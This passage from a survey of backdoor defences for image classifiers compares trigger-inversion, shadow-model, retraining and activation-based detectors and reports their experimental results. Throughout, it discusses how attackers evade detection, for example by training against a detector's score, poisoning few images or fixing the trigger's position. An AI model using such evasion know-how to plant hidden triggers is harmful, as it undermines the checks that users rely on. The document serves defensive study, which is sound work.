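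The search does prune the mask, and Wang and colleagues detected squares much larger than 7×7 on traffic signs, so the 38-pixel threshold does not apply to the size of the patch itself. But the defender cannot work out beforehand how large a patch the search can detect. How far the mask shrinks depends on which parts of the patch the network learned to rely on, and the changes needed to reach ordinary labels may be much larger or smaller in another model.

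### Which labels the attacker uses

The outlier test also needs most labels to be harmless, because the median and the MAD are meant to reflect ordinary labels. On traffic signs, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels had a backdoor with its own trigger. On digits, the method could detect at most 3 target labels out of 10. The search still recovered the right triggers, but so many masks were small that none was an outlier. An all-to-all attack makes every class a target, which leaves no harmless labels for comparison.

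A single search over all images also assumes that the trigger works on pictures of every class. If it works on only one class, there may be no small change that moves pictures of all the other classes to the target label. Wang and colleagues propose a separate search for each pair of source and target labels, and this detected a backdoor that made the classifier label one digit as another. It multiplies the number of searches by the number of labels, though they suggest that a divide-and-conquer scheme could reduce the extra computation.

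### Adding assumptions about shape, or replacing the size test

Later methods also searched for a trigger but changed the criteria for choosing one. According to Xiang and colleagues, one of these methods, TABOR, penalises masks that are too large, scattered over the image or away from the edges. A defender who uses it therefore assumes a compact patch near the border. Xiang and colleagues object that glasses on a face and a sticker on a stop sign do not sit at the border, and that a trigger can have several separate pieces. Experiments by Pang and colleagues also cast doubt on the assumption that triggers are compact, because nine faint pixels at random positions worked better as a trigger than the same nine in a square.

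*Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Guo, Wang and colleagues, describes a version of TABOR that penalises only size. It penalises the mask and the pattern's colours outside the mask, and adds the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) to the L1 norm. Guo and colleagues had noticed that recovered triggers often covered the planted one but were larger, whereas those in the Neural Cleanse tests were pruned. The objective they give for the tests where they saw this has no size penalty, which may explain part of the difference.

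TABOR then prunes the recovered trigger. The program puts the trigger on clean images and looks for the smallest set of pixels in those images that still leads the model to the target label. Pixels of the trigger outside this set are probably irrelevant, so TABOR drops them. The outlier test no longer uses the size of the mask but the score

log((|M| − |M̂|) / d²) − log(a)

where |M| and |M̂| are the norms of the mask before and after pruning, d² is the number of pixel positions in the image and a is the share of images that the recovered trigger sends to the label. A low score points to a planted trigger. The new assumption is that a planted trigger works more reliably than an accidental one and loses less when the program prunes it.

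Guo and colleagues tested this on 100 backdoored models, 20 for each of five datasets, with triggers of different shapes, sizes and positions. TABOR found the correct target label in all 100, though in 11 of them it also flagged a harmless label. Neural Cleanse found the correct label in 54, including only 5 of 20 on traffic signs and 2 of 20 on ImageNet. It also gave false alarms on the clean traffic-sign and ImageNet models. When Guo and colleagues replaced only the outlier test in Neural Cleanse, it found the correct label in 82 models, so more than half of TABOR's improvement over Neural Cleanse came from no longer judging a label by the size of its mask.

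The advantage did not show up in a later comparison on the standard patch. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), by a different team from Neural Cleanse, tested both methods on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models and 20 with a yellow 3×3 corner trigger. TABOR detected all 20 backdoors but also flagged 3 clean models, while Neural Cleanse detected 19 and flagged 1. The original size test already worked about as well as it could on a small square, so TABOR's additions had little to improve.

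The same comparison included a method with a topological prior, which Hu and colleagues published in 2022. The prior favours masks whose parts are connected, for example one solid piece over scattered specks, as well as masks with few pixels. This excludes many accidental patterns, but the assumption of connectedness fails for scattered triggers. The method detected 18 of the 20 patch backdoors and flagged 1 clean model. Its recovered triggers had an average ASR of 92.48%, almost the same as the 92.40% for Neural Cleanse, so any benefit from the prior must lie in harder cases.

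### Fixing the width in advance

Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest mask that reaches a fixed success rate. Xiang and colleagues instead fix the mask and search for the pattern with the highest success rate. For a 32×32 image, they use squares 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 pixels wide, all in the top-left corner. For each square and each pair of source and target classes, they search for the pattern that moves the most source images to the target class. They then average each pair's success rates over the five widths and count the model as backdoored if the highest average exceeds a threshold. Fixing the mask simplifies the search and removes the need to tune λ.

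The method assumes that a small square can hold enough of the trigger to set off the backdoor. The squares generally range from 8% to 22% of the image's width, and the largest covers just under 5% of its area. Xiang and colleagues could not raise the upper limit because a larger square has room for a picture of the target class, and then even a clean model would give the target label. They argue that a backdoor that needs a larger square would probably look suspicious anyway. Neural Cleanse makes the same argument about stealth.

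They support the assumption with experiments on cropped triggers. Their nine attacks used objects that could plausibly appear in the scene, such as a butterfly, a rainbow, a tennis ball and sunglasses. When they cropped the trigger to 64% of its original size, the ASR ranged from 40% to 96%. At 36%, it was below 50% in five of the nine attacks. These figures understate what a search can achieve, because a crop keeps whatever is in the middle of the trigger, while a search can choose the most effective pattern for the space. Still, they show that a fragment is not always a good substitute for the whole trigger.

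The detector separated all nine backdoored models from their clean versions, and any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 would have worked. Neural Cleanse detected only two of the nine, even with λ tuned in its favour. Much of this gap comes from the choice of attacks. Each trigger worked from a single source class, which the basic form of Neural Cleanse is not designed for, and Xiang and colleagues compared their detector with that form instead of the version that searches over pairs of labels.

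A search in one corner also assumes that the trigger works anywhere in the image. This is reasonable if the attacker pasted the trigger into many places during training, but Xiang and colleagues showed that it fails for a trigger in a fixed place. They trained a network with the butterfly always in the bottom-left corner, then moved the butterfly at test time. The ASR was 99.7% in the original place, 47.8% one row higher, 14.4% one column to the right and 4.1% at random positions.

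The standard BadNets square also sits in one fixed corner, so a search in the opposite corner could miss it. The defender could search everywhere, but squares 3 to 7 pixels wide fit into a 32×32 image in 3,930 ways, and each would need a search for every pair of classes. Fewer searches would probably be enough, since a square only has to contain the trigger, not match its outline. Xiang and colleagues regard fixed triggers as unrealistic because they are fragile. That is true for a sticker in front of a camera, but an attacker who edits image files can put the patch in the same place every time.

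### Moving the size limit out of the pixels

All these methods describe the trigger as a patch of pixels, so they have trouble with filters and warps that alter the whole image. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), by Wang, Mei and colleagues, who later wrote *UNICORN*, introduced a different method called FeatureRE. In FeatureRE, the trigger may change every pixel, but it must act through a small part of the network's internal features.

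The idea came from studying six kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, focusing on the neurons in the last convolutional layer that contributed most to the backdoor. On most triggered images, these neurons had similar values no matter what the picture showed. The other features could vary freely without changing the label. Triggers that look different in the image thus have a similar effect in this layer.

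FeatureRE splits the network into a first part A, which turns an image into features, and a second part B, which turns features into a label. It searches for an image transformation F, which is itself a neural network, and for a mask m over the features. The program minimises

L(B((1 − m)·a + m·t), y)

where a is the list of features of a clean image, y is the label under test and t is the average value of the masked features on images altered by F. The expression inside B is the patch formula again, with features in place of pixels. The program overwrites a few features with the trigger's usual values and checks whether the label changes to y. If the recovered backdoor works on more than 80% of images, the model counts as backdoored.

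On CIFAR-10, FeatureRE detected all 20 models with a BadNets patch, 18 of 20 with a filter, 18 of 20 with a warp and 19 of 20 with a trigger that varied from image to image. It flagged 1 of 20 clean models. TABOR detected all 20 of the same patch models, but only 5 with a filter, 3 with a warp and 3 with a varying trigger. FeatureRE also examines pairs of source and target classes, and it detected 9 of 10 all-to-all backdoors. The Neural Cleanse outlier test has no harmless labels for comparison in those models.

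The method still assumes that the trigger is small. By default, the mask may cover at most 5% of the features. When Wang and colleagues lowered the limit to 3%, detection of the image-dependent triggers fell from 19 to 17 of 20. At 10%, it stayed at 19, but false alarms rose from 1 to 2. The method therefore tolerates some error in the limit, at least for this attack. A limit on features is also less restrictive than one on pixels, because a large pair of sunglasses may involve no more features than a small square.

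FeatureRE also limits the average squared difference between the original and altered images. For an opaque patch, this difference equals the share of the image the patch covers multiplied by the average squared change inside it. A patch can be large or strongly contrasting, but one that is both may exceed the limit, so FeatureRE keeps part of the old restriction on pixels.

A backdoor also may not have to keep to a few separate features. The team tested an attacker who controls training and adds a term to the loss that mixes the trigger's features with ordinary ones. FeatureRE's detection accuracy, the share of clean and backdoored models that it classified correctly, fell from 98% to 65%. The added term also lowered the model's clean accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36% and its ASR from 99.98% to 93.67%. A customer with a strict accuracy threshold might have rejected such a model, but one with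 no clean model for comparison might well have accepted it.

*UNICORN* goes further and lets the search choose the space in which the trigger is small. It describes a triggered image as

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

Here φ converts the image into another representation, the mask and pattern overwrite part of that representation, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into an image. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary patch formula. For a filter, which changes every pixel, the search looks for a φ that confines the change to a limited part of the representation. Two neural networks serve as φ and φ⁻¹, and the program trains them together with the mask and pattern, so a scan took 2.7 times as long as one with Neural Cleanse.

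With so much freedom, the search could find many transformations that fool the model but have no link to the planted trigger. Wang and colleagues therefore require the altered image to look like the original and the recovered trigger to keep its effect when the program swaps in other features from clean images. Without the second requirement, the average ASR of the recovered triggers in one test fell from 94.25% to 64.56%. With all the constraints, UNICORN detected 19 of 20 patch backdoors, the same as Neural Cleanse. It also detected all 20 filter backdoors and 18 of 20 warp backdoors, while Neural Cleanse detected 2 and 8, respectively.

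Wang and colleagues limit the mask to 10% of the transformed space, a constraint they took from Neural Cleanse. They tested this limit on patches of different sizes by measuring how similar the effects of the recovered and planted triggers were inside the network, where 1 is a perfect match. With a 5% limit, the similarity was 0.83 for a 3×3 patch, 0.78 for 6×6 and 0.69 for 9×9. With 10%, it was 0.88 for the 3×3 patch and 0.77 for the 9×9 patch. Raising the limit to 20% increased the similarity slightly for the 9×9 patch, to 0.79, but reduced it to 0.80 for the 3×3 patch.

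The best limit still depended on the size of the patch, even though the mask was no longer measured by its pixel count. The 10% limit was a reasonable compromise for these three sizes, but even the 9×9 patch covers only 8% of the picture. A defender who expects larger triggers would have to choose the limit without knowing the trigger's size.

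## Second position: generate many possible triggers and train against them

A defender who wants to avoid assuming a single size limit can write a program that generates random triggers in many sizes, positions and colours, and then train on all of them. The defender can either train a detector to tell backdoored models from clean ones, or retrain the suspect model to give the correct label even when an image carries a trigger. In both cases, the defender hopes the training will also work against the attacker's trigger, although the program probably never generated it.

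The assumption about the trigger is now built into the program that generates the triggers. Whoever writes the program decides which sizes, outlines, textures, positions and opacities it can produce, and these choices define a family of triggers. Experiments are needed to determine how well the defence works on triggers outside this family.

### Which triggers belong to a family

Take a program for 32×32-pixel images that draws opaque squares 2 to 5 pixels wide, each in a single random colour and at a random position. It can produce 3,486 masks and, with about 17 million colours, some 58 billion triggers. Suppose the attacker uses either a striped 10×10 patch or a white line 20 pixels long and one pixel high:

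| Property | What the program draws | Striped 10×10 patch | White 1×20 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 4 to 25 pixels | 100 pixels: outside | 20 pixels: inside |
| Outline | Square | Square: inside | Line: outside |
| Texture | One colour | Stripes: outside | One colour: inside |
| Position | Anywhere | Inside | Inside |
| Opacity | Opaque | Inside | Inside |

A trigger falls outside the family if even one of its properties is out of range, so the family's 58 billion triggers include neither the patch nor the line. The largest square covers a quarter of the patch and has the wrong texture. It covers at most 5 of the line's 20 pixels, along with 20 pixels outside the line. On Pang and colleagues' measure of overlap, where 1 is a perfect match, the best square scores 0.25 against the patch and 0.125 against the line, even though the line has fewer pixels than the square.

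If the program gave every pixel its own random colour, it could in principle draw any texture, but in practice it would draw only coloured noise. If each colour value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that all 27 values in a 3×3 patch exceed 0.9 is 10^−27. The program would almost never draw the standard white BadNets square, so its usefulness depends on which triggers it is likely to draw.

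A defence may still work on a trigger outside the family it was trained on. The model may respond to a fragment of the trigger, or the detector may have learned to recognise something that backdoors have in common. But testing on new triggers generated by the same program cannot show that the defence works outside that family.

### MNTD: a detector trained on home-made backdoors

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). The defender needs a small set of clean images and must be able to send images to the suspect model and read its output for each class, but does not need the model's weights.

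The defender first trains 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones, called shadow models. In the experiments, the defender had only 2% as many images as the original training set, so the shadow models were poor. On CIFAR-10, the clean ones were right 39% of the time, compared with 61% for the models under test. For each backdoored shadow model, a program draws a trigger, a target label and a poisoning rate between 5% and 50%. It then stamps the trigger on images with

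x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

This is the patch formula with t for the pattern and an added transparency α, which is 0 for an opaque patch.

In 80% of cases, the mask is a square 2 to 5 pixels wide at a random position. A quarter of these squares are opaque, and the others have a transparency between 0.5 and 0.8. In the remaining 20%, the trigger covers the whole image with a transparency between 0.8 and 0.95, so the family has no sizes between 5×5 squares and the full image. The program draws every pixel value at random, so all the triggers look like noise. Every attack is all-to-one.

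The second step is to train the detector, a small network with two layers. The defender sends ten query images to each shadow model and joins the outputs into one list, which has 100 numbers if there are ten classes. From this list, the detector computes a score for how likely the model is to have a backdoor. Training minimises

Σᵢ L(META(Rᵢ(X); θ), bᵢ)

where X is the set of query images, Rᵢ(X) is the list of outputs from shadow model i, θ stands for the detector's weights, and bᵢ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. The program adjusts both θ and X. The queries start as random noise and gradually turn into images on which clean and backdoored models behave differently. Without this tuning, detection was up to 30 percentage points worse. Preparing the detector for MNIST took about 14 hours, but checking a new model then took less than 3 milliseconds.

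Xu and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. On new opaque squares from the family, MNTD's AUC was 99.77% on MNIST and 91.95% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.43% and 53.71% for Neural Cleanse. The home-made backdoors were essential to this result, since a version of MNTD trained only on clean models to detect anything unusual had an AUC of 61.63% on MNIST and 63.99% on CIFAR-10.

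The team then tried five shapes that the program could not draw: an apple, a heart, a diagonal, marks in the corners and a watermark. All change more pixels than a 5×5 square. The AUC ranged from 96.73% to 99.93% on MNIST and from 89.38% to 97.57% on CIFAR-10. Four of the five shapes were easier to detect on CIFAR-10 than the small squares from the family, perhaps because a larger trigger has a stronger effect on the model.

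These results are good evidence that MNTD can handle new sizes and outlines, but little evidence that it can handle new textures, because all five shapes contained the same random noise as the training triggers. Another experiment partly tested texture by using a version of the Trojan attack, whose triggers do not have random colours. With an 8×8 trigger on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 98.87%. MNTD also detected all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 98.62%, although it had trained only on all-to-one attacks.

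The paper claims that MNTD makes no assumptions about the attack strategy, but it also acknowledges, more accurately, that MNTD's distribution does not capture every kind of trigger. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Meta Backdoor Analysis*, an undated student paper, Wu, Hu and colleagues also claim that their detector, which looks for triggered images instead of backdoored models, makes no assumptions about the attack strategy. They draw its training triggers from MNTD's formula, so it too depends on a chosen family of triggers.

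### Universal Litmus Patterns: new textures of the same size

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) trained a similar detector in *Universal Litmus Patterns* and tested it on new textures. Litmus patterns, like MNTD's queries, are images the defender sends to a model to see how it responds. Training again adjusts the images and the detector together, but adds a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels to make the patterns smoother. It also switches off random parts of the shadow models so that the patterns do not depend too much on one network.

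The family was much narrower than MNTD's. Kolouri and colleagues made 20 small patches, trained on backdoors with ten of them and tested on backdoors with the other ten. The patches were 7×7 pixels on Tiny-ImageNet and 5×5 on the other datasets. They appeared in a random corner on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at random positions on traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. Each backdoor sent images from one source class to one target class.

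With ten litmus patterns, the AUC on the unseen patches was close to 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.90 or 0.96 (depending on the network) on traffic signs, and 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet. With ten images of untuned random noise instead, the AUC was 0.86 on MNIST and between 0.54 and 0.59 on the other datasets. The detector therefore generalized to new textures, at least among patches of the same size and general style.

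The method generalized less well to patches of a different size. On traffic signs, five litmus patterns had an AUC of 0.88 on one network and 0.96 on another when the training and test patches were the same size. The AUC was 0.83 when the method was trained on 7×7 patches and tested on 5×5 patches, and 0.80 when the sizes were swapped. Changing the width by two pixels hurt detection more than much larger changes did for MNTD. MNTD's varied training may explain this, since it included square triggers of four widths and triggers that covered the whole image. But the two studies also used different networks and attacks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

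Kolouri and colleagues think that each litmus pattern becomes a collection of triggers, and that a backdoored model responds because one of them resembles its own trigger. If they are right, detection should be weaker for triggers that are less like those used in training, which fits the result for trigger size.

An attacker who has a copy of either detector can evade it by adding the detector's score to the training loss, so that the backdoored model is trained to be scored as clean. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a version of MNTD that gives the detector random weights, keeps them secret and tunes only the queries, so the attacker can train only against a substitute detector. Under this attack, this version's AUC on small-square triggers was 88.54% on MNIST and 94.83% on CIFAR-10.

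### When the trigger fits the family but the model does not

Later tests found a problem with MNTD unrelated to the trigger. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) used triggers drawn from MNTD's own program. It notes that a high AUC only means that backdoored models usually score higher than clean ones. A user with one suspect model also needs a threshold that separates the two groups.

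MNTD's published code sets the detection threshold at the median score of the test models, half of which have backdoors. A user with one model has no such group, so Qiu and colleagues used the median score of the shadow models instead. The detector's accuracy was then between 49.8% and 52.5%, about the same as guessing. For one MNIST detector, the median was −4.69 for the shadow models and 15.70 for the test models. With a threshold of −4.69, it must have flagged almost every model, whether or not it had a backdoor.

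The scores also depended on how long a model had trained. When Qiu and colleagues trained the clean CIFAR-10 models for eight passes through the data instead of four, the AUC on small squares fell almost to 50%. With VGG11, a larger network, it was 43.2%. It dropped to 13.3% when the clean models trained for twice as long as the backdoored ones, so the detector usually gave the clean model the higher score. MNTD's scores in these tests at least partly reflected the amount of training.

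A defender could vary the length of training and the type of network among the shadow models, just as MNTD varies the triggers. Xu and colleagues trained detectors on five types of network that classify cats and dogs, then tested each detector on a sixth type. They had some success, with AUCs between 81% and 90%. But the defender now has to guess how the attacker trained the model as well as what the trigger looks like, and each new combination requires more shadow models.

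*NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested MNTD on eight backdoored models with a wider range of triggers. MNTD detected an all-to-all attack on digits and a Post-it note on traffic signs with a probability of at least 99.9%. Its program would almost never draw a solid-coloured object like the Post-it note, so the detector generalised to a new texture in this case. But it never detected a backdoor on CIFAR-10 that needed both a red square and a yellow triangle. For four face recognisers with triggers such as sunglasses and lipstick, and for a colour filter on traffic signs, the detection probability was between 49% and 60%.

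Veldanda and colleagues suspect that MNTD fails on the faces because its developers evaluated it only on small datasets and networks. The triggers could also be the cause, since lipstick and sunglasses are unlike any trigger in the family. The experiment changed the triggers, the data and the networks together, so it cannot separate these explanations.

### Learning all the working triggers of one model

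A defender can avoid shadow models by generating triggers for the suspect model alone. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) start by planting one 3×3 trigger in a CIFAR-10 model and running trigger inversion many times from different random starting points. The searches found a continuous range of 3×3 patterns, many with a higher ASR than the planted trigger.

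This range of patterns makes it harder to repair the model. In unlearning, the defender stamps a recovered trigger on clean images and retrains the model on the stamped images with their correct labels. If the defender uses only one recovered pattern, the model may learn to ignore that pattern and still respond to the attacker's. Qiao and colleagues therefore produced the whole range by training a generator, a network that turns random noise z into a 3×3 pattern G(z).

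A generator usually learns from examples, but the defender has no examples of working triggers. The method, called MESA, gets around this by testing the generator's patterns on the suspect model. Let F(G(z)) be the average probability of the target class when the pattern is on clean images. For a chosen strength β, the program minimises

max(0, β − F(G(z))) − λ·I(G(z); z)

The first term penalises patterns weaker than β and is zero for the rest. With this term alone, the generator could produce the same strong pattern every time. The second term rewards variety through I, an estimate of the mutual information between the noise and the pattern, which is high when different noise leads to different patterns. The weight λ balances the two terms. The defender repeats the training for several values of β, since raising β limits the generator to fewer, stronger patterns.

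To find the target label, the defender runs the search for every class and looks for one with patterns whose attack success rate is above a chosen threshold. The defender then trains the model for ten more passes through the clean images, adding newly generated triggers to about 1% of them and keeping the correct label on every image.

Qiao and colleagues tested 51 black-and-white triggers and some with random colours. The 512 possible black-and-white patterns of 3×3 pixels reduce to 51 when rotations, mirror images and negatives count as the same pattern. The repair reduced the ASR from 92.3–99.8% to 1.2–5.9%. When the repair used a single recovered pattern, the ASR afterwards ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%, so some models still had a working backdoor. The defender had 8,000 clean images, which is more than many users would have.

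All these tests used triggers from the family that the generator can produce. It can produce any texture, but the patch is always an opaque 3×3 square, because the method requires the defender to know the trigger's approximate size. The defence also stamped its patterns at random positions, as the attack had. The defender therefore had to know that the trigger works anywhere, though not where it was in a particular image. A 3×3 square fits into a 32×32 image in 900 places. If the backdoor responded in only one of them, as it may when the attacker always stamps the same corner, even the correct pattern would raise the average F by only about 0.001.

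The defender could run the search for several patch sizes, but a large patch can fool even a clean model, which is why Xiang and colleagues used squares of at most 7×7 pixels. Veldanda and colleagues ran the method on their eight models, and it did not identify the target label in any of them. When they gave it the correct label for the face recogniser with the sunglasses trigger, the repair lowered the ASR from 99.98% to 1.88%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 97.89% to 77.64%.

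### NNoculation: noise first, real triggers later

In its first stage, NNoculation retrains the suspect model on clean images and noisy copies of them, all with their correct labels. Each noisy copy has between 10% and 60% of its pixels replaced with random values, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 51.2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The replaced pixels are scattered over the whole image and are not meant to look like a trigger.

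Almost every patch trigger is outside this family. Even at 60% noise, the chance of replacing all nine pixels of a given 3×3 square is only 1%, and the square would then be filled with random colours and surrounded by more noise. Resemblance to the trigger therefore doesn't explain why the method works. Veldanda and colleagues argue that the noise makes the model rely more on the unchanged parts of the picture. They also raise the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, to push the model away from what it learned from the attacker.

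More noise and a higher learning rate weaken the backdoor, but they also reduce clean accuracy. The defender tries a grid of settings and discards those that reduce accuracy on the clean validation images by more than 3 percentage points, then picks the highest remaining learning rate and the highest remaining noise level at that rate. This rule needs no information about the trigger. For the model with a colour filter as its trigger, the rule gave 60% noise and a learning rate four times the lowest in the grid.

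The second stage begins once the model is in use. The old and repaired models both classify every incoming image. If they disagree, the system returns the repaired model's label and sets the image aside. Both models are about equally accurate on clean images, so many disagreements should come from images with the trigger. After setting aside 200 images, the defender trains a CycleGAN, a pair of generators that learn to convert one kind of image into another without matched examples. One generator learns to make clean images look like those set aside, and so learns to add the trigger. The defender then applies it to clean images, keeps their correct labels and retrains both models on the results.

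Veldanda and colleagues tested this on triggers of very different kinds, with the trigger on 20% of the incoming images in most of the tests. All figures are percentages:

| Task | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after first stage | ASR after second stage | Clean accuracy, before and after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixel pattern, all-to-all | 95.91 | 0 | 0 | 97.76; 96.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Red square with yellow triangle | 99.9 | 4.36 | 2.31 | 87.71; 84.14 |
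| Traffic signs | Post-it note | 99.82 | 13.37 | 0 | 95.46; 93.01 |
| Traffic signs | Colour filter | 90.06 | 3.28 | 3.24 | 95.08; 92.3 |
| Faces | Sunglasses | 99.98 | 35.22 | 0 | 97.89; 92.03 |
| Faces | Lipstick | 91.51 | 32.34 | 0 | 97.19; 93.15 |
| ImageNet | Red square | 100 | 43.45 | 0 | 71.88; 68.27 |

The ASR ranged from 0% to about 43% after the first stage and from 0% to about 3% after the second. The first stage alone also reduced the ASR of a warp trigger to 0% on both digits and traffic signs. No other method described here does as well on triggers so far outside its training family, but this one lowered accuracy by up to 5.9 points on the tasks in the table.

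Noise and the higher learning rate each lowered the ASR for sunglasses, which was still 98.14% after ordinary retraining on clean images. It fell to 71.71% with noise alone, 75.29% with the higher learning rate alone and 35.22% with both. For lipstick, noise alone gave a lower ASR than the combination (24.3% compared with 32.34%), so the selection rule does not always find the best setting.

The second stage works well because the incoming images contain the real trigger, so the defender no longer has to guess its size, texture and position. But it works only after the attacker has used the trigger many times. For the sunglasses model, the ASR fell almost to zero if more than 4% of incoming images had the trigger. An attacker who needs to fool the system only once might never supply enough images, and after the first stage, a single attempt with the sunglasses would still succeed about 35%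 of the time.

An attacker could also plant several triggers and hold one back. Veldanda and colleagues tried this on a face recogniser with lipstick, eyebrow and sunglasses triggers, each with its own target label. The attacker used the first two until the defender had retrained the model, then switched to the sunglasses. By then the sunglasses trigger's ASR had already fallen to 6.67%, and another round of retraining reduced it to zero.

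The method's results also depend on how many clean images the defender has. The face dataset provided nine validation images per person. With only about two per person, the ASR for sunglasses was 87.37% after the first stage and 33.71% after the second, and clean accuracy fell to 85.58%. On ImageNet, with a quarter of the original validation set, the ASR was still 65.86% after the first stage but fell to zero after the second.

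## Third position: ignore the trigger and look for its effects in the network

A third group of defences examines the network instead of trying to describe the trigger. Planting a backdoor changes the network's weights and its activations, the numbers its neurons compute for an image. A defender who can recognise that change does not need to guess the patch's size, outline or texture.

Each of these defences replaces an assumption about the trigger with one about how a backdoor changes the network. If that assumption is wrong, the defence can miss even the standard trigger, a square in the corner of the image.

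### Splitting each class in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) relies on the idea that clean and poisoned images get the same label for different reasons. A backdoored network labels a clean speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of what is printed on it. It gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because it has detected features of a stop sign together with the sticker. The two images should therefore produce different activations.

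The defender trains the network on the untrusted data, runs every training image through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. For each label, the defender reduces these activations to ten numbers per image and splits the images into two groups with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearer of two centres. K-means returns two groups even for a clean class, so the defender needs another test to tell whether one of them is poisoned.

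Chen and colleagues propose three tests for whether a group is poisoned. The quickest compares the sizes of the two groups in a class, since clean classes tended to split fairly evenly (70 to 30 at worst), while a class with 15% poisoned images usually split 85 to 15. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the two groups separate, with a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. The most reliable test, exclusionary reclassification, trains a new network without the suspicious group, then has it classify that group. The test divides the number of images that receive their training label by the number that receive the most common other label, and the group counts as poisoned if this ratio is below 1. For the digit 0, the ratio was 0.01 for a poisoned group and 15.18 for a clean one.

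In the digit experiments, the trigger was a small pattern of inverted pixels in the corner. With 10% of the data poisoned, the clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of the images into clean and poisoned, compared with 58.61% when it used the raw pixels. The method made no errors on stop signs with a Post-it note. It worked on the digit attack even though the attack was all-to-all, because it examines each class separately.

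The method requires access to the training set, which must contain enough poisoned images to form a group separate from the clean ones. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested it on patterns that act like triggers in models nobody had attacked. The silhouette scores for sets containing images with these patterns overlapped with those for entirely clean sets. The method thus depends on traces left by planting a backdoor, and a pattern can change a model's predictions without such traces.

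### Looking for one unusual direction

Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, also works on the training set, but ranks the images instead of splitting them into groups. For each label, the program computes the features R(xᵢ) of every image and subtracts their average R̂. It then finds the direction v along which the results vary most, using singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation. Each image gets the score

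τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

If the trigger adds the same strong signal to all the poisoned images, v should point roughly along that signal, and the poisoned images should have the highest scores. The defender chooses an upper limit ε on the poisoned fraction of a class, removes the highest-scoring fraction 1.5ε of its images, and trains a new network on the rest.

Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the two groups are far enough apart. Let μ_D and μ_W be the average features of the clean and poisoned images, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. A sufficient condition is

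‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where ε is now the actual poisoned share. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the averages must be at least 7.7σ apart, and if only 1% is poisoned, 24.5σ. The condition contains nothing about pixels, but it favours an attacker who poisons fewer images.

In most runs with the pixel, X and L triggers, the removal step left fewer than ten of the 250 or 500 poisoned images, and the retrained network's attack success rate (ASR) was within about a percentage point of a clean network's. In the worst case, the original network had learned the backdoor poorly, with an ASR of 74.2%, and 57 of 250 poisoned images remained. Retraining still cut the ASR to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network.

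The trigger's appearance may therefore still matter indirectly, because a mark that the network barely detects can leave only a weak trace. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) similarly notes that feature clustering does not separate poisoned and clean images well when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. By this reasoning, a large, conspicuous patch should be easier to detect, but Tran and colleagues used only tiny marks, so their tests do not show this.

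The technique is still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

### Changing the size and position of the patch

*PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the size and position of the patch affect such a method. It assumes that the clean and poisoned images in a class lie in different linear subspaces, which are flat regions of feature space, like two tilted sheets of paper in a room. These regions may cross, so the images need not form two distinct clusters.

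For each class, the program collects the features of all the images in a matrix X and finds the main directions P in which they vary. It then looks for one weight per image, forming a vector a of length 1, that maximises

aᵀXᵀ(I − PPᵀ)Xa

The factor I − PPᵀ removes the component along the main directions. This should leave little of the clean images and more of the poisoned ones, so the poisoned images should receive larger weights. If two bell curves fit the weights much better than one, the class is probably poisoned. The program converts this difference in fit into an anomaly index, much as Neural Cleanse does for mask sizes, and flags any class whose index is above 3.

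On traffic signs of 32×32 pixels, Wang and colleagues obtained these values for the poisoned class:

| Patch size | Anomaly index | Patch position | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 12.96 | Top left | 17.94 |
| 4×4 | 14.58 | Top right | 14.06 |
| 5×5 | 10.04 | Bottom left | 14.26 |
| 6×6 | 11.46 | Bottom right | 10.43 |
| 7×7 | 12.67 | Middle | 13.08 |

All ten values are far above 3, and the index does not fall steadily as the patch grows. Two triggers that covered the whole image, one of them a watermark, also had an index above 3. The table covers only patches up to 5% of the image, but the full-image triggers suggest that the method, unlike Neural Cleanse, has no upper limit on trigger size.

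The number of poisoned images mattered much more. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the index was about 2, too low for detection, while every attack was detectable above 10%. The attacks were also weaker at 5%, with an ASR of 65% on ImageNet photographs and 80% on traffic signs, but an attacker might accept that to stay hidden.

PiDAn also did well against attacks meant to hide the trace. One of them, TaCT, trains the network on additional "cover" images that carry the trigger but keep their true labels, so the network learns to change the label only for images from certain classes. With the threshold at 3, PiDAn detected 98% of the classes poisoned this way on ImageNet and 96.7% on traffic signs.

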